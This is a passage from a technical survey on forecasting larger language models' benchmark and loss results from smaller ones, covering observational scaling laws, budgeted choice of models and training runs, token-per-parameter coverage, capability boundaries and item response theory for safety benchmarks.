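An evaluator who relies on released models can't set how many there are of each size, and the available models may not follow a single scaling trend. In the figures that Ruan and colleagues collected, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, took about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train and answers 31% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, took about a seventeenth of that compute, and answers 58% correctly. (Its compute figure excludes the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.) Evaluators need a common axis for comparing such models before they can choose among them.

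### One curve for many families

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed building that axis from benchmark scores and called the resulting curves observational scaling laws. Owen had already pooled models from different families, but used compute as the axis.

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first of these sums accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

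Let $S_m$ be the three component values of model $m$. The method assumes that

$$\ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \alpha + \beta^{\mathsf T} S_m, \qquad S_m \approx \nu_f + \theta_f \log C_m,$$

where $E_m$ is the model's error on the task of interest, $C_m$ its training compute and $f$ its family. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every model, so all the families share one curve. Families differ only in $\nu_f$ and $\theta_f$, which describe how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The general-ability component did rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family.

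To make the axis easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's capability into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well. In their fit for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, each tenfold increase in this Llama-2-equivalent compute adds 2.04 to the log-odds of a correct answer if the model writes out its reasoning, and 1.09 with ordinary prompting. For a model that starts at 17%, a tenfold increase would raise accuracy to 61% with written reasoning and to 38% with ordinary prompting.

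"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested extrapolation by fitting curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicting the performance of the other 30, which used up to 75 times as much. Capability scores predicted the held-out models' performance better than compute or parameter count did. The curves published in May 2024 also gave reasonable forecasts for 20 models released afterwards, including Llama-3.1-405B. Extrapolating from compute within a single family was less dependable. Qwen1.5 and OPT each gave an accurate extrapolation on one task and a poor one on another. All the predicted quantities were capability scores, not safety metrics.

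Predicting the score of a model that does not exist yet is harder than predicting the scores of the held-out models in these tests. Ruan and colleagues placed each held-out model on the axis using its measured benchmark scores. An untrained target has no scores, so the evaluator must first predict its position, perhaps by extending its family's line to the planned compute. An error in that position carries over to the final prediction. With a slope of 2.04, misjudging the target's Llama-2-equivalent compute by a factor of two changes a predicted score of 61% to 46% or 74%.

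Splitting the models by compute also made part of the test easier than it looks. The fitted models included Phi-2, which is more capable than the held-out BLOOM despite using less compute, so predicting BLOOM was closer to interpolation along the capability axis. Ruan and colleagues repeated the check on four tasks, this time holding out the most accurate models. Across both kinds of split, three-component capability scores had much lower overall error than compute or parameter count in seven of eight comparisons.

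Later work has modified the approach. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for more differences between model families and models the correlations among benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, which predicts the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks from the available ones. BenchPress did better than observational scaling laws on a sparse public table, but the paper describes the older method as better suited to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone. Zhang and colleagues repeated the component analysis on post-trained models. Three components again explained about 95% of the variation, but only one rose clearly with compute. If that holds generally, evaluators can't predict the other two for a larger model by extrapolating from compute.

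### Testing twelve models instead of 47

Fitting such a curve to a new benchmark can still mean testing dozens of models. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well, using a V-optimal criterion. Let $S$ be a matrix with one row of component values for each candidate model, and let $S_{\mathcal M}$ contain only the rows for a subset $\mathcal M$. They look for the subset, up to a maximum number of models, with the smallest value of

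$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(S^{\mathsf T} S\,\left(S_{\mathcal M}^{\mathsf T} S_{\mathcal M}\right)^{-1}\right).$$

As with the straight line, the variance of the prediction for a candidate with component values $s_m$ is proportional to

$$s_m^{\mathsf T}\left(S_{\mathcal M}^{\mathsf T} S_{\mathcal M}\right)^{-1} s_m.$$

The trace is the sum of these variances over all the candidates, including those that the evaluator doesn't test.

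The calculation needs only existing benchmark scores, so the evaluator can choose the models before running the new test and use the same subset for several tests. However, the formula is exact only for a straight line with equal scatter around it, and Ruan and colleagues fit a sigmoid.

The matrix $S$ in the published formula also has no column for the intercept $\alpha$. With a single component, the trace reduces to the sum of squared component values over all candidates, divided by the same sum over the chosen ones. A subset taken entirely from one end of the range could minimise that ratio but would give poor estimates of the intercept and slope. Adding a column of ones to $S$ would fix this.

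Ruan and colleagues include or exclude whole model families, because they expect these subsets to be easier to interpret and more likely to be adopted. With 21 families there are about 2.1 million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all.

Testing whole families has a statistical drawback, because models from the same family tend to deviate from the shared curve in the same direction. If half of the variance around the curve is common to all members of a family, the average of twelve models from four families of three is only as precise as the average of six independent models. The slope estimate loses less precision, because a deviation shared by a whole family cancels out when the evaluator compares that family's small and large models.

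Ruan and colleagues tested their selection method on three versions of GSM8K: ordinary prompting, written-out reasoning, and a majority vote over five written-out answers. They selected subsets from the 47 models at or below the compute of Llama-2-7B, fitted curves to them, and measured the squared error on the 30 models above it. Twelve selected models captured the trends about as well as all 47, and the curves were already close with slightly more than eight. Randomly chosen subsets did much worse, even with 16 models, although the plotted random examples come from a single random seed. Model selection is rarely tested beyond the fitted range of compute, but this test predicted only mathematics scores and used the larger models' own benchmark results as input.

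The held-out test does not cover the exact lists of models that the paper recommends, because Ruan and colleagues chose those lists from all the available models and always included Llama-2. The twelve-model list consists of Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon models, with sizes from about 1 billion to 180 billion parameters. These models vary in general ability and programming ability. The selection criterion does not ensure that they differ in safety training, so an evaluator who wants to predict refusals or sycophancy would have to arrange that separately.

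The criterion also minimises the total variance at the candidates rather than the variance at a stronger target, so if most candidates are small, it favours precision for small models. Suppose the running example has twelve candidates, four at each size, and the evaluator can test six. With the intercept included, the V-optimal choice is three models with 1 billion parameters and three with 100 billion, and the variance at the 1,000-billion target is $0.83s^2$. Testing two of the 1-billion models and four of the 100-billion models instead would lower it to $0.69s^2$.

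To minimize prediction variance for a single target, the evaluator would replace $S^{\mathsf T}S$ with $s^* s^{*\mathsf T}$, where $s^*$ contains the component values expected for that target. The trace then equals the prediction variance at that target alone, which is the criterion used in c-optimality. The evaluator would have to guess $s^*$, and the formula would not account for error in that guess.

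### A curve for the best models at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues kept compute as the scale variable. To handle the differences between models, they fitted a curve to the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given level of compute (the 0.98 quantile), and called this curve a capability boundary. They used thousands of models and six capability benchmarks from a public leaderboard. For a dangerous capability, such a boundary is arguably more useful than an average, because one unusually capable model may be enough to cause harm.

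They chose a high quantile over the maximum because a single outlier can determine the maximum. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base model scored 8%.

The boundary is the sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues fit it by minimising a pinball loss. A model at a distance $r$ above the curve adds $0.98r$ to the loss, and a model equally far below adds $0.02r$. Points above the curve therefore count 49 times as much, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models remain above it. (The actual loss is slightly smoothed to make the fitting easier.)

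### Choosing models under a cost limit

The V-optimal method limits the number of models, so a 180-billion-parameter model counts the same as a 1-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the total cost of testing, and assume that each model's cost is proportional to its parameter count. They call their method a balanced I-optimal design.

As with any non-linear curve, the design depends on a guess at the parameters. The procedure starts with a small anchor set, which contains two models near the lowest and highest compute and up to two near the steepest part of the curve. An initial fit provides the guess. The next step is to work out what a test at each level of compute would reveal, using the Jacobian, the list of the curve's derivatives with respect to its four parameters $y_0$, $L$, $a$ and $\beta$:

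$$j(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \sigma \\ L\sigma(1-\sigma) \\ L\sigma(1-\sigma)\,z \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma(a+\beta z).$$

Each entry is the rate at which the curve's height at $z$ changes when one parameter changes. On the flat parts of the curve, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is close to zero, so a test there gives almost no information about $a$ and $\beta$, but it still helps locate the floor or the ceiling.

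For a set of models $D$, the information matrix is $M(D) = \sum_{i \in D} j(z_i)\,j(z_i)^{\mathsf T}$, plus a tiny constant on the diagonal for numerical stability. Zhang and colleagues divide the range of compute into $B$ bins with roughly equal numbers of candidates. They look for the affordable set with the largest value of

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} j(\tilde z_b)^{\mathsf T} M(D)^{-1} j(\tilde z_b) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{b=1}^{B} \ln(n_b + \varepsilon),$$

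where $\tilde z_b$ is the midpoint of bin $b$, $n_b$ is the number of chosen models in it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite for an empty bin. The average prediction variance at the midpoints carries a minus sign, so a larger total means a lower variance.

The logarithms favor an even spread of models over the bins, because a second model in a bin adds about 0.69 to that bin's logarithm and an eleventh adds only 0.10. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this spread matters compared with the variance. Spreading the tests gives some protection if the guessed parameters are wrong, since the bins depend on the candidates and not on the guess.

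The search is greedy. At each step, the algorithm calculates how much each model that still fits the budget would improve the total, divides that improvement by the model's parameter count, and adds the model with the highest result. A 70-billion-parameter model must therefore improve the total ten times as much as a 7-billion-parameter one to be chosen first. The algorithm stops when no model that fits the budget would improve the total. Greedy search can miss the best set, so Zhang and colleagues also tried swapping chosen models for others afterwards, which helped only modestly.

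This procedure uses each model's compute and size but not its score, which is a weakness when estimating a high quantile. Fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same compute and normally the same parameter count, so each normally offers the same gain for the same testing effort. In the data up to June 2024, 167 of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B. The procedure can determine how many of them to test but not which ones. On average, only one in 50 models at a given level of compute lies above the boundary, so a small subset could easily miss it.

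Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to the chosen models and measured how well those boundaries described models released in the following period. The error fell quickly as the budget grew and levelled off between 20% and 50% of the budget needed to test every candidate. They summarise the result as nearly matching the full fit with about 20% of the budget. A 5% budget was enough for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning). GPQA may need few tests because its boundary rises so little, reaching only 42% at $10^{24}$ FLOPs, compared with 25% for guessing.

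These percentages are shares of total parameters. If the algorithm picks mostly small models, 20% of the parameter budget can cover far more than 20% of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Ruan and colleagues, don't report a comparison with randomly chosen models of the same total size. Some of the saving may arise because fitting a four-parameter curve doesn't require thousands of models. The results therefore don't show that three models would be enough for an evaluator with 15 candidates.

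### Drift over time

A curve fitted to existing models is useful for predicting a future model only if new training methods do not move the curve. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary in each of the first three, and compared it with models from the next period. They measured coverage, the share of new models that score at or below the old boundary, which should ideally be 98%.

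Coverage stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MUSR, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning tasks). This standard is looser than it seems, because coverage cannot exceed 100% and so even a boundary that is far too high misses by at most two points. If the boundary is too low, a two-point miss means that 4% of new models exceed it, twice the intended share. The average coverage error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also report the pinball loss, which does penalise a boundary that is too high, though lightly.

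The boundary moved on MATH Level 5, where more new models than intended scored above the old curve, most clearly between the first two periods. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests instruction following. These departures were mostly in the middle and upper parts of the compute range. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries were still above the best new scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

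In a separate fit with parameter count and release date as inputs, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, even though the boundary based on compute was fairly stable. One likely reason is that developers now train small models on much more data, which raises compute but not parameter count. Whether a trend appears to drift can therefore depend on the scale variable used.

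The comparisons between periods test transfer over time, not extrapolation in scale, because they stay within the range of compute that the older models covered. The result on 20% of the budget has the same limit, so it is not evidence that a selection made on that budget can predict a model trained with ten times more compute than any in the set. None of the six benchmarks measures safety.

### Aiming the budgeted design at one target

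To predict one target at $z^*$, an evaluator could turn this method into a c-optimal one by replacing the average over bins with the variance at $z^*$. In the greedy search, the reduction in variance from adding candidate $i$ would become

$$\frac{\left(j(z_i)^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} j(z^*)\right)^2}{1 + j(z_i)^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} j(z_i)}.$$

The numerator is large if the current curve's errors at the candidate and at the target are strongly correlated, so correcting one also corrects the other. The algorithm would still divide the result by the candidate's cost. It could keep the term for an even spread as protection against a wrong guess, or split the weight between the target and the bins.

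How much this helps depends on which part of the sigmoid the existing models cover. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to its log-odds, and the evaluator can test models at four levels of compute, each ten times the last. The target model uses ten times as much compute as the largest of these. Every test has the same variance $s^2$, as in the information matrix above, and the same cost. The table compares two cases with $n$ tests in total. In both, the evaluator has to estimate the floor and the ceiling along with the other two parameters.

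| True scores at the tested levels | True score of the target | Variance at the target, even split | Variance at the target, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% | 98% | $30s^2/n$ | $29s^2/n$ |
| 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% | 88% | about $21{,}000s^2/n$ | about $14{,}000s^2/n$ |

If the tested models already reach the upper bend of the curve, choosing the split to best predict the target gains almost nothing over an even split. If they stop halfway up, the best split cuts the variance by about a third, but the prediction is useless with either split, because we cannot tell from scores up to 50% whether the curve will level off at 60% or at 100%. With 100 tests and $s$ equal to 5 percentage points, the standard error is 2.7 points if the models reach the upper bend and 60 points if they stop halfway.

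An I-optimal criterion that averages variance within the tested range would barely reveal this problem, because with an even split the variance at each of the four tested levels is $4s^2/n$ in both cases. A c-optimal criterion would reveal it before any tests were run, provided that the guessed curve was roughly right.

If the evaluator instead assumes a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the best variance in the second case drops to $3.4s^2/n$, and the standard error drops to about 0.9 points. Nearly all of that precision comes from assuming the ceiling, which the evaluator cannot confirm with any model in the tested set.

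## Choosing the next training run or test as results arrive

In a sequential design, the evaluator uses the results so far to choose the next test. The evaluator fits the curve, calculates how uncertain the prediction for the larger model still is, runs the test that should reduce that uncertainty most for its cost, and then refits the curve. Researchers have tried this method almost entirely on training loss, not on safety metrics.

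### One purchase at a time

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has tested one model at each of the three sizes, so the variance at the target is $2.33s^2$. The table uses the same test costs as before.

| Next test (parameters) | Cost | Fall in variance at the target | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | $0.24s^2$ | $0.24s^2$ |
| 10 billion | 10 | $0.083s^2$ | $0.0083s^2$ |
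| 100 billion | 100 | $0.97s^2$ | $0.0097s^2$ |

The large model would reduce the variance most, but the small one would reduce it by far the most per unit of cost. Each further small model helps less than the last, but the evaluator would still choose four in a row before switching to a 10-billion-parameter model. Dividing the variance reduction by cost therefore favours cheap tests far from the target. One remedy is to divide by a power of the cost, such as $\text{cost}^{0.4}$, so that a hundredfold price difference counts as a factor of about 6. The evaluator would then choose one small model and then a 100-billion-parameter one.

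In this example the evaluator could have planned the whole sequence in advance, because the variance of a straight-line fit does not depend on the results. Waiting for results is useful when they can change the plan, as they can if the curve is non-linear, the scatter is unknown, or several curves fit the data about equally well.

### The algorithm in "Spend Less, Fit Better"

Li and colleagues designed the SL² ("Scaling Laws, Spend Less") algorithm for curves with this last problem. The user supplies a formula with $p$ parameters, a list of possible training runs with their costs, and the target configurations. The algorithm then works as follows.

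1. Carry out the $2.5p$ cheapest runs, to have enough data for a fit.
2. Fit the formula from 64 different starting values. A complicated formula can end up with quite different parameters depending on where the fitting starts.
3. For each fit, estimate the covariance of the parameters as $\Sigma = (J^{\mathsf T}J/\sigma^2 + \Lambda)^{-1}$. Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the curve at the completed runs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the calculation stable when the data barely constrain a parameter.
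4. Group the fits that make similar predictions at the target and keep the best-fitting member of each group. Give the survivor of group $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is larger the smaller its squared error on the completed runs.
5. Calculate the uncertainty at the target, $V$, from the formula below.
6. For every remaining run that the budget allows, calculate the expected fall in $V$ and divide it by $\text{cost}^{0.4}$. Carry out the run with the highest score.
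7. Return to step 2 until the budget is used up.

With $T$ target configurations, the uncertainty is

$$V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k w_k \operatorname{tr}\!\left(J_k \Sigma_k J_k^{\mathsf T}\right) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_k w_k \left\lVert \hat f_k - \bar f \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the list of target predictions from fit $k$, $J_k$ contains their derivatives, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the predictions. The first sum is the ordinary prediction variance within each fit. The other sum measures how much the fits disagree with one another.

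Suppose two equally weighted curves predict scores of 60% and 88% for the same target, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Each curve's own variance is 25, and the disagreement between them adds $14^2 = 196$, because each prediction is 14 points from their mean. The total standard error is therefore about 15 points, but an evaluator who kept only one curve would report 5. To reduce the disagreement, the evaluator needs to test at a scale where the two curves predict different scores.

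In step 6, the formula for the expected fall in the first sum is much like the one for aiming a design at a single target, but averaged over the fits. The expected fall in the second sum is harder to calculate because it depends on a result nobody has yet. SL² recalculates the weights and target predictions for each result in the range that the current fits make plausible, then averages the disagreement that would remain.

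### Results on 65 scaling laws

Li and colleagues tested SL² by replaying training runs that other researchers had already completed. They grouped the runs into eight tasks, each varying something different, such as model size, the amount of data, the learning rate and batch size, the vocabulary, or the mixture of training texts. Pairing each task with up to ten formulas from earlier work gave 65 scaling-law instances. In each instance, the algorithm chose which results to see from a pool of runs that took less compute, and the researchers scored how well the fitted curve predicted training or test loss on held-out target runs, most of which took more compute.

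The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the target results, and negative for worse ones. Li and colleagues counted scores below $-1$ as $-1$. The table averages their published scores over the eight tasks. On six tasks, the three budgets are 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all the available runs. On the other two, where the runs differ less in cost, the budgets are 20%, 35% and 50%.

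| How the next run is chosen | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| V-optimal over the target region | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| At random | -0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | -0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Fitting the same formulas to every available run gives an average of 0.71, lower than SL² achieves with a fraction of the runs. Li and colleagues attribute this to imperfect formulas. When no setting of the parameters fits both small and large runs, adding many small runs pulls the curve away from the target. Fitting only the more expensive half of the runs gives an even lower 0.61, so dropping the cheap runs is not enough by itself.

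Most of the improvement over D-optimal selection comes from choosing runs to improve predictions at the target, which the V-optimal rule in this comparison already does. Keeping several rival fits adds little on average but helps more when the fits disagree strongly. For one formula for learning rate and batch size, SL² reached 0.71 within 5% of the budget, compared with 0.57 for the V-optimal rule and 0.16 for the D-optimal rule. Over all ten formulas for that task, however, SL² averaged 0.22 even at the largest budget.

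Like SL², the V-optimal and D-optimal rules refitted the curve after every result, so the comparison does not measure how much sequential testing gains over an optimal list fixed in advance. SL² chooses each run without planning for later ones, which is awkward when runs take weeks and developers would rather start them in batches. Li and colleagues note that it may also fail if the metric changes abruptly beyond the tested runs and the formula doesn't allow for that.

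### How many runs at each size

Even an exactly measured training loss can lead to a wrong forecast if the researchers chose poor hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. A scaling law describes the best loss attainable at each model size, and finding that loss takes many runs. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. They could not fit a usable curve with 4 or 16 random hyperparameter settings per size. The curve was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256.

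They then worked out how to divide a budget of tuning runs between sizes. As in the running example, the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, so an error $\epsilon_j$ at size $j$ shifts it by $h_j\epsilon_j$, where $h_j$ is that size's weight. For four equally spaced sizes and a target one step above the largest, the weights are $-1/2$, $0$, $1/2$ and $1$, so an error at the largest size shifts the prediction by the same amount and an error at the second-smallest size has no effect.

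The error in question is the gap between the best loss found and the best loss attainable. Near the best settings, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them. Suppose that only $\gamma$ independent directions matter in the space of settings. The share of random settings with a gap below $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\epsilon^{\gamma/2}$. The best of $M$ random runs should be roughly where that share equals $1/M$, so the expected gap is

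$$\epsilon_j \approx A_j M_j^{-2/\gamma_j},$$

where $A_j$ depends on how widely the losses vary. Doubling the number of runs halves the gap if $\gamma = 2$ and quarters it if $\gamma = 1$. If 100 runs are enough at a size with $\gamma = 2$, about 14 give the same gap with $\gamma = 1$, but about 860 are needed with $\gamma = 3$. Lourie and colleagues found that $\gamma$ falls towards 1 as models grow, which makes large models easier to tune.

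Let $c_j$ be the cost of a run at size $j$. Minimising $\sum_j |h_j|\,\epsilon_j$ for a fixed total cost gives

$$M_j = \left(\frac{2\,|h_j|\,A_j}{\gamma_j\,\lambda\,c_j}\right)^{\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+2)},$$

where the evaluator adjusts $\lambda$ until the runs use up the budget. The absolute values make this a worst-case calculation, since errors with weights of opposite sign would partly cancel.

Suppose each run takes four times as much compute as a run at the next size down, as happens when model size and training data both double. Let $\gamma$ be 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger ones, and let the losses vary equally widely at every size. A compute budget equal to about 940 of the smallest runs then covers roughly 89 runs at the smallest size, 13 at the third and 10 at the largest. The second size, which has zero weight, keeps a single run to anchor the fit. The ten largest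 runs use 68% of the budget.

Lourie and colleagues have not yet carried out this protocol. The evaluator has to assume values of $\gamma$ beforehand, but the first results at each size would show whether they were reasonable. Better tuning would also not remove all the uncertainty. When Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but levelled off at very different losses.

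### Varying the training data as well as the size

Sequential selection can only choose from the runs on offer, and a common kind of ladder leaves a gap that no choice of sizes can fill. Developers often train every model in a series on the same number of tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. Twenty is a popular ratio, following the Chinchilla study. The standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

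$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E.$$

The first two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited data, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In practice, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are often close. If they are equal and $D = kN$ for every model, the formula reduces to

$$L = \left(A + B k^{-\alpha}\right) N^{-\alpha} + E.$$

The tests can determine the sum in brackets, but not how it divides into $A$ and $B$. This doesn't matter if the target has the same ratio $k$, but it does if the ratio changes. Suppose the ladder uses 20 tokens per parameter, the target uses 200, and both exponents are 0.3. The extra data halves the part of the loss above $E$ if the whole bracket comes from limited data, but changes nothing if it all comes from limited model size.

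Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derive a check that developers can make before training. They require the variance of the worst-determined combination of $A$ and $B$ to be at most 100 times that of the best-determined one. For equal numbers of runs at two ratios, $k_1$ and $k_2$, their condition can be written as

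$$|u_1 - u_2| \;\ge\; \frac{2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2}{10}, \qquad u_i = k_i^{-\beta}.$$

For 20 runs split evenly between two ratios, with $\beta = 0.28$, ratios of 20 and 400 tokens per parameter give $u$ values of 0.432 and 0.187. The difference of 0.245 exceeds the required 0.222, so the design meets the condition. Ratios of 20 and 100 give a difference of 0.157, below the required 0.226. Training a model at 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times as much compute as training one of the same size at 20. The wider spread may also be unnecessary, because the condition is an approximation for nearly equal exponents. In an exact calculation for the ten model sizes in the paper, the variance ratio for 20 and 100 is 80, which is within the limit. Kricheli and colleagues therefore recommend doing the exact calculation before training begins.

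They also trained models with 5 to 77 million parameters and compared two designs. One used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other crossed ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data. The crossed design predicted the loss of held-out models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and cut the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156. Many of those comparisons reuse the same trained models with different random starts for the fitting, so they are far from independent. On ten public collections of training runs, some with models above 1 billion parameters, designs with more varied ratios did better only about half the time. The algebra is convincing when the target's ratio differs from a ladder's single ratio, but the evidence that still more variety helps at large scale is mixed.

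### No single way of choosing runs is best everywhere

In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents handle the whole process, including the choice of formula. The agents bought recorded results from a priced catalogue and used them to predict larger runs in 30 tasks. The eight agent systems had median $R^2$ scores between 0.72 and 0.75 when they were given all the results for free, and between 0.24 and 0.57 when they had to choose which to buy. The predicted outcomes include loss, downstream accuracy and image-segmentation error, but no safety metric.

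Many agents saved money by skipping results they needed. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict segmentation error for 22 groups of vision models. It bought eight results in each of four groups but only two small-scale results in each of 14 others, and assumed that the error fell at the same rate in all of them. Its $R^2$ was $-10.8$, and those 14 groups caused 96% of the squared error. A few larger-scale results from those groups could have revealed the mistake.

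Meng and colleagues also tried simple rules for choosing runs, with a fixed power law. At 2% of the full cost, choosing the cheapest runs in every group gave a median $R^2$ of $-1.46$. Spreading the choices over each group's cost range gave about zero, which is still useless for prediction, and at 10% of the cost no rule exceeded 0.09. These results are much worse than those Li and colleagues report at a similar budget. But Meng and colleagues kept only tasks that the power law fitted poorly even with all the data, and their simple rules ignored the results as they came in.

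*ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares four ways of choosing runs: varying the training length at fixed model sizes, varying the model size at fixed compute, random search, and CARBS, a sequential method that favours settings likely to give a low loss. The target used 20 times as much compute as the largest run allowed in the search. The outcomes came from a statistical model fitted to thousands of real checkpoints, not from new training runs, so that model's errors affect the comparison. CARBS found good settings quickly, but it concentrated its runs in a small region and predicted the best model size for the target poorly. With data from CARBS, a simple power law predicted loss better than the Chinchilla formula for language models, but worse for models that combine images and text. No pairing of a selection method with an extrapolation formula was best on both benchmarks.

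Successive halving also saves money, by stopping weak runs early. A developer might start 64 runs with different settings, train each for one unit of time, keep the half with the lowest loss, train those up to two units, and continue until one run reaches 64 units. This takes 256 units in total, compared with 4,096 for completing every run. The method suits finding the best settings at one size, including the tuning that scaling laws require. It is a poor way to choose points for a safety curve, because the runs with the lowest loss may not be typical in their safety, and stopping the others hides how much models of the same size differ.

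Fitting a curve sometimes doesn't help predict which option will be best at a larger size. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which training dataset would produce the best larger model. Kricheli and colleagues point out that eight scaling-law methods fitted to models with 100 tokens per parameter did no better than ranking the datasets at a single size. The running example suggests one reason. With one model per size, the difference between two extrapolated lines has a variance of $4.67s^2$, while the difference between two measurements at the largest tested size has a variance of $2s^2$. The direct comparison is less noisy and gives the right order unless the lines cross before the target. It can help a developer choose between two safety-training methods, but it cannot estimate the failure rate of either in a larger model.

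### Using these methods for a safety metric

The results for SL², the tuning rule, token coverage and *ScAn-Bench* all concern loss, which is unusually easy to predict. Lourie and colleagues' curve predicted the loss of their 268-million-parameter model with an error of only about 0.004 bits per character. These methods would work as well on a safety metric only if the metric followed the chosen formula up to the target, with little enough scatter that a few dozen tests could reveal the trend.

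The algorithm would also need a more realistic noise term. SL² uses the same noise variance for every candidate, but the precision of a measured failure rate depends on the rate itself. If model scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds and each test has 400 items, the total variance is 0.26 for a model that fails half the time and 0.38 for one that fails 2% of the time. An evaluator can calculate the total variance for each candidate from the current fit and use it in place of $\sigma^2$.

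A developer gets a loss from every checkpoint at almost no extra cost, but a safety score may require post-training the checkpoint and running the test. The developer should therefore divide each candidate's selection score by the full cost of one more safety measurement. This favours checkpoints and released models over new training runs, provided their post-training is comparable to the target's.

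Lourie and colleagues' rule needs a larger change, because tuning aims to minimise loss rather than a safety metric. The error at each size would come mainly from model scatter and the finite number of items. If that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models tested, the best allocation is the one given earlier for a straight line with unequal costs.

An evaluator can also predict the target's loss first, then convert it into a safety score using the relation between loss and safety score in the smaller models. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reached similar scores on several capability benchmarks whenever their losses were equal, even if their architectures differed. They warn that changing the training data breaks this link, and they did not test safety metrics or post-trained models. An evaluator would have to check that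 models with equal loss and the same safety training also fail safety tests equally often.

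## Choosing benchmark items by how much they reveal

Many benchmark items are nearly useless. For example, if every model refuses a prompt, one more refusal reveals almost nothing. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, measures how informative each item is, much as the information matrix does for model sizes. Researchers have tried IRT on real safety benchmarks, but they have rarely done so with the methods for choosing models and training runs.

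### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The most common version of IRT has two parameters for each item. The probability that a model passes the item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model passes half the time, and the discrimination $a$ determines how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. The log-odds of passing are linear in ability. On a set of harmful requests, passing usually means refusing, so "ability" is a tendency to refuse rather than a skill.

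To calibrate a benchmark, the evaluator has many models answer every item, records each answer as a pass or a fail, and estimates the parameter values that make those answers most probable. Only the difference $\theta - b$ matters, so the scale has no natural zero, and by convention the abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A common procedure, marginal maximum likelihood, first estimates the item parameters by averaging over that distribution of abilities, then holds them fixed and estimates each model's ability. The evaluator can then place a new model on the same scale using its answers to a few calibrated items, even if other models answered different ones.

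Exam boards calibrate items on thousands of people, but studies of language models usually have far fewer test-takers. With so few, an item can separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones by chance, which makes its best-fitting discrimination infinite. To measure how much this distorts the choice of items, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. Adding a prior that treats extreme values as unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Items that look the most informative may therefore look that way partly by chance. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust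 Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examines when IRT distorts claims about benchmarks, including when there are few models or when their abilities do not follow a bell curve.

### What one answer is worth

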